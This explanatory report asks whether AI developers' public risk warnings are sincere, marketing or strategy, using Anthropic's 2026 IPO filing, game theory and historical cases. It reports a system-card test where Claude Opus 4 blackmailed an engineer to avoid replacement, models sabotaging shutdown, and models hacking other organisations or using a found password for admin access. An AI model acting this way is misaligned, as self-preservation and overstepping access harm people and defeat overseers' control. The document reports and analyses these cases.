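# Whether AI developers' public admissions of risk are sincere warnings, strategy or marketing

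## What AI developers have admitted, and three ways to read it

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say publicly that the technology could cause mass death, permanent loss of human control over machines, or human extinction. They continue to build and sell it. Some observers think the warnings are honest, while others think they are advertising or a bid for favourable laws. This report uses "admission of risk" to mean any public statement by a developer that its own technology, or the kind it builds, could cause serious harm, or that nobody can yet show it to be safe.

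Anthropic's 2026 share sale shows why people argue about such statements. On 26 October the San Francisco company, which makes the chatbot Claude, published its S-1, the registration statement that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. According to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), 93 of its 335 pages covered risks, including the concern that advanced AI systems, without enough safeguards and oversight, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most that any company had raised in a first public offering, and the stock, priced at $83, opened at $111.50 on 19 November. That day the chief executive, Dario Amodei, again listed losing control of powerful systems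 among the dangers, in a message reprinted in part in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

### The companies and the outside evaluators

Only a handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, work at the leading edge of general-purpose AI. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's seven founders all worked at OpenAI before leaving in 2021 to build what they described as a safety-first company. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* covered that history in 2023. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, makes the Gemini models. Meta and xAI also build large models. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX.

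AI developers work with new models weeks before release and have early data on the next ones months ahead, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out, so they are often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government has seen. This gives some importance to the few outside bodies that can examine the models. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task AI agents (systems that carry out work on their own) can complete without help. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, tests models for dangerous abilities such as skill in cyberattacks, often before release. Neither sells the models it examines, but both need the developers' cooperation to see a model early, which limits their independence.

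### Four kinds of admission

The most familiar kind of admission is a general warning in a speech, interview, essay or open letter. The standard example is a 22-word statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, along with several hundred others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning. They signed voluntarily, but they committed themselves to very little, since the statement contains no date, mechanism, company name or proposed law.

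A warning that includes a probability can still be vague. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gave Amodei's estimate as a 10% to 25% probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the figure as a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported a more definite warning from Amodei on 12 September 2026: unless companies gave more time to safeguards, AI agents acting as a swarm could be capable of seizing the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months. Because that forecast has a date, it can turn out wrong, although Amodei could still say that companies had avoided the danger by giving more time to safeguards.

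Findings in system cards are far more specific. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, dangers and safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company and had access to email. The model could infer from the messages that a newer system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of the test, the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs. Because the card describes the model's behavior, the circumstances and the frequency, other researchers can build a similar test and check the result.

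More than a year later the episode was still in the news. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors* mentioned it alongside a report, also from May 2025, that OpenAI models had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The shutdown result is not an admission, because it came from an outside group, Palisade Research, but press accounts often mention the two together. Developers first published system cards voluntarily. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to release some safety information with new models, but they still choose most of the tests and all of the wording.

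Incident reports describe events that have already happened outside the laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, OpenAI said on 21 July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC7 noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Other reports concern human misuse. In 2025 Anthropic said that hackers, very probably working for the Chinese state, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies.

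Such reports are as specific as system cards, with named models and countable targets, and outsiders can also check them with the victim. They are mostly voluntary, but a company is less free to withhold one than to skip a speech, because the victim may disclose the break-in first.

US law requires companies to discuss risk in securities filings such as Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026. Lawyers do much of the drafting, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) named the firms as Wilson Sonsini for Anthropic, and Cooley and Wachtell for OpenAI. Companies still choose the wording and how much space each danger gets. Anthropic's S-1 is much more specific about some dangers than others. Its sentence about humanity is as vague as the 2023 statement, but Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the filing also describes a model that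 used a password it had found to gain administrator access to someone else's system.

### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- February 2019: OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, citing possible misuse. It released the model that November.
- 2021: The seven founders of Anthropic left OpenAI and set up their own company.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement. In the same year OpenAI began calling for an international AI authority modelled on the United Nations nuclear watchdog, according to Daily Sabah.
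- May 2025: Anthropic published the blackmail finding in its Claude Opus 4 system card.
- November 2025: Anthropic reported the cyberattack on about 30 organisations.
- February 2026: Anthropic revised its safety guidelines. The new version has one column for what the company refuses to do on its own and another for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but will not forswear alone.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software.
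- June 2026: On the first of the month Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, reported OpenAI's own filing a week later. Both companies called for a way to slow frontier development worldwide, and both released new flagship models, all within a fortnight, as Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, observed.
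- July and August 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their models, the Hugging Face attack among them. OpenAI paused part of its training in August, and more of it in September.
- 8 September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and accused the frontier laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him.
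- 12 September 2026: Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Altman agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and added that this did not mean stopping.
- Late September 2026: Reuters reported on Anthropic's draft prospectus, including the line about existential risk.
- 26 October and 19 November 2026: Anthropic made its S-1 public, then began trading on the Nasdaq exchange.

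### Three readings

On the sincere reading, developers warn of risks because they believe the warnings. On the marketing reading, they issue or keep up warnings because a dangerous product looks powerful to buyers and investors. On the strategy reading, they warn to turn rules or public attention in their favour.

The most direct support for sincerity comes from insiders stating their own beliefs. Hubinger, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of extinction within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) under control. Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI's head of alignment, had just joined that company's board when he wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence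 without better alignment. Axios, whose writers had heard similar warnings from Amodei for years, also reported that Anthropic's staff see the danger as "a clear reality, not hype". Discussions of sincerity often cite Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, but his estimate concerns the danger, and someone could share it while thinking the companies are thoroughly cynical.

Gary Marcus, an academic and a prominent critic of AI hype, said the June 2026 talk about a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". He thought the companies were trying to calm a public backlash, and so were selling reassurance more than power. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna come closer to the marketing reading defined above. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) treats predictions of doom and paradise as two forms of the same hype, since both assume that the machines are, or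 soon will be, enormously capable.

The best-known advocate of the strategy reading is David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who served as the Trump administration's top AI adviser. He has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and argues that it wants government regulation to sideline competitors. Yann LeCun, the French researcher who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has made a similar argument, Daily Sabah reported. Another version of the strategy reading is that companies talk about the distant future to draw attention away from present harms. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says that "the real danger is not in the future" and points to job losses, surveillance and concentrated power today. Her remark is about where the harm lies and does not address whether companies are distracting from it on purpose.

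A single statement can fit all three readings, as the proposals Anthropic and OpenAI made in June 2026 illustrate. Both companies were worried about, or looking forward to, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain and proposed a worldwide mechanism for temporarily pausing frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI predicted self-improvement by March 2028, treated it as a goal, and suggested a multilateral body that could "slow frontier development if necessary".

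The proposals could be sincere, since a company that feared self-improving AI and expected its rivals to press on regardless would ask for a joint slowdown. They could also be marketing, since investors reading them would learn that both firms thought they were close to building an extremely valuable machine. Or they could be strategy. An international body with power over the pace of development would bind Google and the Chinese laboratories as well as the firms that proposed it, and Anthropic gives up little in the meantime by setting a condition that hardly anyone expects the world to meet.

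The three readings differ over why developers admit risk, and motives are hard to observe. But the readings lead to different expectations about what a developer would do if circumstances changed. A developer that means its warnings should keep giving them even when they frighten customers away. One that warns as advertising should soften its language once the language hurts sales, and one that warns as lobbying should lose interest when the rules it asked for begin to burden it.

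Looking for a single motive in a large company may also be a mistake. One document can include the work of a researcher who runs a test because the result worries her, a lawyer who words the risk factor to protect the firm from lawsuits, and a communications team that picks the day of release. In the same filing, Anthropic warned of AI evolving beyond what people can understand and control and effectively put its market opportunity at $40 trillion, according to a calculation in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. People can disagree about the motive even for one employee's post. When Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone, some people saw a communications blunder, which would imply that he meant it, and others saw calculated fear marketing ahead of the share sale, according to Axios.

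Mixed motives are one reason to separate three questions: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker benefits from it, and whether it is true. People on every side of the debate conflate them. President Trump, quoted by Tom's Hardware, called the AI companies' concerns "a hoax", suggesting both that the danger is unreal and that the people warning of it know this.

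## When a speaker's motive bears on whether a warning is true

A warning can be true even if the speaker profits from it, and sincere speakers can be mistaken. Two disasters outside AI illustrate this better than AI can, because their outcomes are now known.

### Belief, benefit and truth

In 2005 Harry Markopolos, a former money manager, told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, that the New York financier Bernard Madoff was very probably running the world's largest Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. He was right, and Madoff confessed three years later. Markopolos may also have wanted a bounty, which would make his warning self-serving as well as true. When the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) interviewed Simona Suh, a lawyer who had worked on the case, the questioner mentioned that Markopolos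 had talked about one.

Staff at the SEC's Boston office, who had dealt with Markopolos before, said that some of his earlier tips had become very good cases while others had come to nothing, and that he could be too quick to believe his sources. If he believed a bad tip and passed it on, his warning would be sincere but false.

A belief that someone holds partly because it benefits them is harder to identify, since they may not know that this is why they hold it. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 may be an example. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) retells how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, concluded the day before launch that freezing weather made it too dangerous to fly. Their managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. Officials at NASA, Thiokol's customer, scorned the recommendation,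 and under that pressure the managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The seals failed and seven people died. The managers may have known they were gambling, but it seems at least as likely that they convinced themselves the launch was safe enough.

People who work for frontier developers are open to the same kind of influence. Their work is important and their shares are valuable if AI will soon be enormously powerful, and they are right to keep their jobs if careful people should build it before careless ones do. Employees can sincerely come to believe both things, and nothing shows that any particular employee did so because of the money. But given this possible influence, even very good proof of their sincerity would not show that their beliefs are well founded.

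### The argument that developers profit from their warnings

Critics who dismiss the warnings usually argue that developers gain when people think AI is dangerous, because a dangerous technology seems powerful. They add that people who gain from a claim will make it whether or not it is true, so their making it is not evidence either way. They conclude that listeners should ignore the warnings.

The last step is correct, but the first is disputed. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the rise in AI investment. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Big Technology, an industry newsletter, argued in September 2026 that warnings are bad marketing when they lead politicians to call for pauses.

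A warning can be informative even when the speaker profits from giving it. A surgeon earns more by operating, yet few patients decide that a surgeon's diagnosis carries no information. Surgeons have reputations and licences to lose, and most also care whether the patient lives. Profit is a reason to suspect that someone would say the same thing whether or not it was true, but that suspicion needs support from the person's record or circumstances.

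Even if all three steps held, they would justify only ignoring the warning and going back to whatever one thought before hearing it. Concluding that AI is safe because its makers profit from calling it dangerous is a fallacy philosophers call the circumstantial ad hominem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. In the book's online resources, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* accepts that executives may be exploiting talk of danger, but holds that their motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. Because the danger could be real either way, it recommends that readers examine the arguments about AI and set the executives' schemes aside.

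That is right about the danger itself. But most people cannot judge for themselves whether anyone could build a machine that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence, so they have to rely on someone who claims to know. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this, agreeing that the profit question bears a little on how far to trust the executives. They also point out that researchers "with zero corporate incentives", including themselves, gave similar warnings years before the companies existed. This is a reasonable point, but it also relies on the speakers' motives.

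### Evidence that outsiders can inspect

How much a speaker's motive should count depends mainly on whether anyone can check the claim without trusting the speaker. Markopolos's complaint was easy to check. H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, told the US Senate that the complaint listed about 30 warning signs, including impossibly steady returns and an unrealistic volume of options trading (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). His consultants said the most critical step in such a case was to confirm the trades with an independent third party.

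In 16 years of complaints about Madoff, the SEC never finished checking his trades against independent records. In 1992 its examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds which securities, but got them from Madoff instead. In a later examination, a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for clearing his trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question, and nobody followed up. Benefits Canada reported that in 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company and was "astonished" when they failed to use it.

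SEC staff rejected Markopolos because he was an outsider, not because of the bounty. Suh said the bounty had no effect on her and that she gave little thought to his motives, but it bothered her that he had no personal knowledge of the fraud. Kotz's full report found that enforcement staff discounted his evidence because he was neither an insider nor an investor. This mistake is closely related to the motive fallacy, because the staff assessed the messenger when they could have checked the trades, which would have looked the same whoever had complained about them.

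Outsiders can check some AI developers' admissions in this way, such as the Claude Opus 4 blackmail result and the break-in at Hugging Face. Once outsiders have confirmed them, it hardly matters whether the developer published them to inform people or to impress them. Independence matters here as much as it did with Madoff's records, because a regulator who asks a company for evidence about itself has not yet checked much.

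Motive still affects what a company leaves out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extreme cases that economists use to study communication. In verifiable disclosure, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, while in cheap talk they can lie freely with no direct penalty. A system card is closer to verifiable disclosure. Inventing a result would be risky because somebody may repeat the test, but a company can quietly leave out a test that went badly, or choose not to run one that might.

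Listeners have little way to check Amodei's forecast about AI agents seizing the internet, or any statement about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. They depend on the speaker's judgement and honesty, so they are right to ask what the speaker gains. Price's rule for handling warnings is that decision-makers should screen out attacks on a warner's character and motives unless the attacks bear on the credibility of the advice.

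Price thought that the journal *Nature* broke this rule when it said in a 2023 editorial that the spectre of all-powerful AI helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The editorial may have been right about the firms, but many of those giving warnings were academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Price doubted that *Nature* had expertise to match theirs.

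A warning can also benefit a company without anyone intending it to. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that his colleagues' fear of AI was no marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be alarm and advertising at once. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argued that investors with so much money at stake need to believe that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and that talk of extinction helps to persuade them, "intentional or not". Because his claim is about the warnings' effect, it could be correct even if Coxon was sincere, and Serazio allows that the risks can be real.

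### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false, but it can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company, Rayco, that is deciding which of two jobs to offer Sally. The hard job suits someone of high ability and the easy job suits someone of low ability, but only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in the easy job with high ability and overwhelmed in the hard job with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if the hard job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and Rayco will learn nothing from her claim.

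Sally can say anything without direct penalty in both versions, but she wants Rayco to know the truth in only one. Most real speakers fall somewhere between the two. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyzes a speaker who knows more than a listener and wants the listener to believe something a little different from the truth. It shows that the speaker can credibly report only a range that contains the truth, and that communication becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences become more alike.

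Suppose, for example, that danger runs from 0 to 100, that the listener initially thinks every level equally likely, and that a developer wants the listener's estimate to be as close as possible to 10 points above the truth. The developer cannot credibly give an exact figure, because a listener who knew this would subtract 10 points, and the developer would then add more.

But the developer can credibly say "low" or "high" if "low" means 0 to 30 and "high" means 30 to 100. The listener takes the middle of the range, and so estimates 15 after hearing "low" and 65 after hearing "high". If the true level is 30, the developer wants the listener to think 40, which is 25 points from either estimate. Below 30 the developer does better by saying "low", and above 30 by saying "high", so it has no reason to lie. With a bias of *b* points, the dividing line falls at 50 − 2*b*. At a bias of 25 points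 the line reaches zero, so "high" covers the whole scale and the listener learns nothing from it.

In this example, the alarming word covers 70 points of the scale and the reassuring word covers only 30. A reassurance from a speaker known to exaggerate danger is therefore more precise than an alarm from the same speaker.

According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a speaker can reveal everything to a listener who wants the same thing, but talk conveys no information when their interests are directly opposed. Developers and the public fall between these extremes. An AI that killed everyone would kill the developers too, so both have an interest in spotting the danger. They may disagree about who should write the rules or how much a company should earn in the meantime.

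Farrell and Rabin also discuss listeners who ignore everything they hear. Both sides can always be acting rationally in this case, because a speaker nobody listens to may as well talk nonsense, and nobody should listen to nonsense. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd when people share a language and have some reason to be truthful. They say people ordinarily start from what the words mean and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Someone who treats every statement by an AI company as noise skips that question and gives the company no reason to say anything true.

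### Costly signals

Actions can sometimes be credible when words are not. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account in 1973, using the example of education. Suppose a degree raises a worker's lifetime pay by $100,000, and the effort of earning it is equivalent to a cost of $60,000 for an able student and $150,000 for a weak one. Only the able student will get the degree, so an employer can learn about ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. The degree works as a signal because it costs weak students more. If it cost everyone $60,000, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing about ability from it.

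An AI developer could show that its warnings are sincere by holding back a finished model or pausing a training run, if the sacrifice would be too expensive for a company that thought its models were safe to make for show. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily a signal can be sent successfully without doing what it is supposed to indicate. A pause during a shortage of computer chips is very fakeable, because the company may have had to pause anyway.

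CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a wider definition in a 2023 brief on AI. It counts as costly any statement or act for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it backs down. The brief describes four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, as when a developer builds expensive testing facilities.
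- Installment costs fall due later, for instance through continuing outside verification.
- Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them over time. Investment in models whose workings are easier to understand is one of CSET's examples.

Under this definition, a promise can be a costly signal even though the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so its strength depends on whether anyone would notice and punish the speaker for breaking it.

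A costly act is mainly evidence of belief. A company that gives up revenue over a stated fear of its own model shows that the fear is sincere, but the fear may still be mistaken. The act is also evidence of danger only to the extent that the company is good at judging danger.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Bayes' rule puts these considerations into one formula:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

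The prior odds are the listener's odds, before hearing the warning, that the danger is real, and the posterior odds are the listener's odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not. A ratio above 1 raises the listener's odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

This example uses invented figures to show the arithmetic. A listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of real danger, which is odds of 1 to 9.

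| What the listener observes | Probability if there is danger | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a firm that warns whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| A warning from a firm equally likely to be honest or a marketer | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | about 17% |
| A warning from a firm known to be honest | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
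| A costly act | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

The second row is closest to the real situation, in which outsiders don't know which sort of firm they are hearing. An honest firm warns 90% of the time when there is danger and 10% of the time when there is none, because honest people sometimes raise false alarms. A marketer warns 90% of the time regardless. The chance of a warning is therefore 90% if there is danger, and 50%, the average of 10% and 90%, if there is none. Hearing a warning multiplies the odds of danger by 90/50, or 1.8, which raises them from 1:9 to 1.8:9, a probability of about 17%. The warning is still evidence of danger, but suspicion about the firm's motive makes it much weaker.

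In the last row, the firm takes the costly step only 60% of the time when the danger is real, because many firms would rather keep the money. The step is still stronger evidence than the doubtful firm's words, because a firm would rarely take it if there were no danger.

The warning should also change what the listener thinks of the firm. A listener who puts the chance of danger at 10% would expect an honest firm to warn only 18% of the time and a marketer to warn 90% of the time. On hearing the warning, that listener should cut the chance that the firm is honest from 50% to about 17%. A listener who began with a 50% chance of danger would cut the chance of honesty only to about 36%, and would raise the chance of danger to 64%. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree more about the speaker after hearing the same warning, because they already disagreed about AI. This may partly explain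 why arguments about the danger so often turn into arguments about motive.

Repeating the warning adds little evidence, because an executive who gave it as marketing would repeat it too. The listener therefore cannot multiply the odds that the warning is true by 1.8 after every interview.

The listener's starting figure is a weakness of the method. Big Technology argues that the risk of AI killing humanity cannot be quantified, and that employees who put it at 10% or more are guessing, however confident they sound. A listener who takes the 10% from the developers' own estimates and then updates on their warnings also counts the same testimony twice. The formula is more useful for comparing pieces of evidence than for producing a credible probability.

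Price would add that a listener can discount a warning heavily and still have good reason to act. His principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the species, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. If someone gives the developers' warnings no weight and so keeps their estimate at 10%, that estimate is still a million times the limit.

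Price considers the objection that such a principle would forbid almost anything if someone described a large enough catastrophe. He thinks the objection is reasonable where the probabilities are tiny, but says that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. His answer depends on the expertise of the people making those claims, so their credibility still matters.

### The interests of those who deny the danger

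People who dismiss the danger often have money at stake too. Jensen Huang, who has rejected talk of AI catastrophe, runs Nvidia. Many developers train and run their models on Nvidia's chips, and it would sell fewer of them if the industry slowed down. Mark Zuckerberg's company, Meta, builds large models and has released many of them for anyone to download, a practice that strict safety rules could end. Swoboda and colleagues note that Nick Clegg, when he was Meta's president of global affairs, was also sceptical of speculative predictions about AI's capabilities. Yann LeCun worked for Meta for years while he argued that fears of extinction were overblown, and he has since founded his own AI company.

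None of this shows that they are wrong, or that they don't believe what they say. Readers can examine LeCun's technical objections to today's models, for example, just as they can examine a safety test. But a critic who discounts Amodei because Anthropic sells AI should also discount Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips. If Huang would dismiss the danger whatever the facts, his dismissal has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence either way, and a listener who put the probability of danger at 10% has no reason to change that estimate.

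Past cases give some reason to be more suspicious of denials of risk than of admissions. Swoboda and colleagues observe that technology executives have typically played risks down, and they cite the tobacco and energy industries. An executive who calls his own product a threat to humanity departs from that pattern. The precedents may not fully apply to AI, because some buyers might take danger as a sign that a product is powerful, and people didn't buy cigarettes for that reason.

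*Cheap Talk* (2018), an entry in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, says that advice becomes noisier as an expert's bias grows, and that decision-makers can do better by asking additional experts. But experts with no stake are hard to find. Big Technology points out that even employees who resign in protest can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

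A listener can more easily work out where each speaker's interests lie and give more weight to statements that go against them. Thiokol's engineers told their employer's customer something it did not want to hear, which was a reason to take them seriously. For the same reason, a listener would learn more from a warning by Huang than from another one by Amodei.

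## The claim that warnings advertise the product's power

A company that sells chips to AI developers obviously gains when people think AI is safe. What a developer gains by calling its own product dangerous is less obvious, and critics who regard the warnings as advertising have to explain it. Their explanation has four steps:

1. A technology that can do enormous harm must be enormously capable.
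2. People who hear the warnings draw that conclusion.
3. Having drawn it, they become more willing to buy the product, invest in the company or work there.
4. Companies issue the warnings to get this result.

The first three steps could be true and the last false, in which case the companies would be advertising unintentionally. Critics tend to argue for the first step and assume the other three.

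### Criti-hype and doom trolling

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* includes the passage. Vinsel was complaining about academics. He wrote that since at least the 1990s university researchers had received significant grants to study the social and moral side of new technologies, and that at their worst they took entrepreneurs' sensational claims and turned them into claims about risks. In this account companies need not plan anything, because the critics believe the sales pitch and repeat it as a warning.

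Vice later interviewed Vinsel for a podcast about AI doom. The meaning of "criti-hype" has since changed. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This is a much more serious accusation because, under this definition, the company itself is the critic and exaggerates on purpose.

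An essay in Quanta Magazine (2026) discusses a story about GPT-4 that outsiders, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, have often repeated. Their version closely follows OpenAI's system card, which leaves out the prompts and interventions by the humans involved. The essay suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". On this account, people who repeat OpenAI's frightening story give the company free advertising.

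The computer scientist Cal Newport calls such publicity "doom trolling". He was responding to *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI systems that improve themselves. In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks readers to imagine Ford announcing, with a fancy animation, that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

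The dilemma hardly covers a company that believes the danger is real and expects a more careless rival to cause it. Newport thinks this is a poor excuse for carrying on. He may be right, but a company that carries on for a poor reason can still be sincere in its warnings.

Gary Marcus, who called the June 2026 warnings "pre-IPO marketing", also argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that campaigners outside the companies who wanted to slow the industry down gave it "essentially free publicity" by insisting that it was about to change the world. He thinks they also helped convince the White House that language models were critical to the country's survival. If he is right, a warning can attract money and official interest even when the person giving it wants the opposite, so a company's success after a warning is little evidence of why the company gave it.

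### When danger shows skill

Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization could surely deal with some work emails. The physician Vinay Prasad likewise says in *Is there a ‘10%’ chance AI kills us all* that people who believe AI could kill everyone will more easily believe that it can match their doctor at giving medical advice, a professional at writing code and a travel agent at planning a holiday.

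Whether this reasoning is sound depends on why the product is dangerous. A model that can break into computers is dangerous because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and companies will pay for the same skill to repair their own software. Newport's burning truck, by contrast, is dangerous because it is defective, so the danger wouldn't make anyone think better of Ford.

Many admissions of risk by AI developers suggest both that a product is capable and that it is flawed. Claude Opus 4 needed some skill to work out from a set of emails that it could blackmail an engineer, but a customer who gives an assistant access to company email wants one that would never try. Similarly, a warning about losing control of AI implies that the product may be very powerful and that it may not follow instructions.

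Even a real skill in one field may not carry over to another. Prasad doubts that an AI that solves a famous mathematical problem can therefore design a virus that kills everyone, or cure all cancers, because biology and mathematics advance in different ways. By the same reasoning, an AI's ability to break into servers is poor evidence that it would be good at medicine.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

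OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 each held back a model it considered dangerous, and critics accused both of seeking publicity. Outsiders could check far more of Anthropic's warning than of OpenAI's.

In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, a model that continued text from a short prompt, and kept back the full one because it feared that people would use it to produce things like fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes that nothing happened after the release except greater intrigue about what OpenAI was building. Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI that July, while the full model was still withheld.

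The order of events fits the marketing reading, but it doesn't show that the warning attracted the investment. The deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing, which was a good reason to invest regardless of how dangerous the text generator was. The harmless release suggests that OpenAI had worried too much about this model. But OpenAI had spoken of possible misuse, and precautions against uncertain dangers often turn out to be unnecessary. In February 2019 most outsiders could not examine the full model, so they had to decide whether to trust OpenAI.

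Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and wrote that a large increase in the model's capabilities had led the company "not to make it generally available" (quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute). The model had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could repair their software first. It also produced a video that Olson calls slick. She found the evidence unsettling, but said that without any insight into the model, it was hard to tell how far the warnings went into scaremongering.

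The UK AI Security Institute did have access, and its paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second kind is a simulated attack on a whole network. The institute's main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial systems. A newer version that the institute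 tested in May finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

These tests confirm that Mythos was much better than earlier models at carrying out a long attack, and the institute that ran them was not selling the model. But the testers told Mythos to attack and gave it network access. The simulations also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

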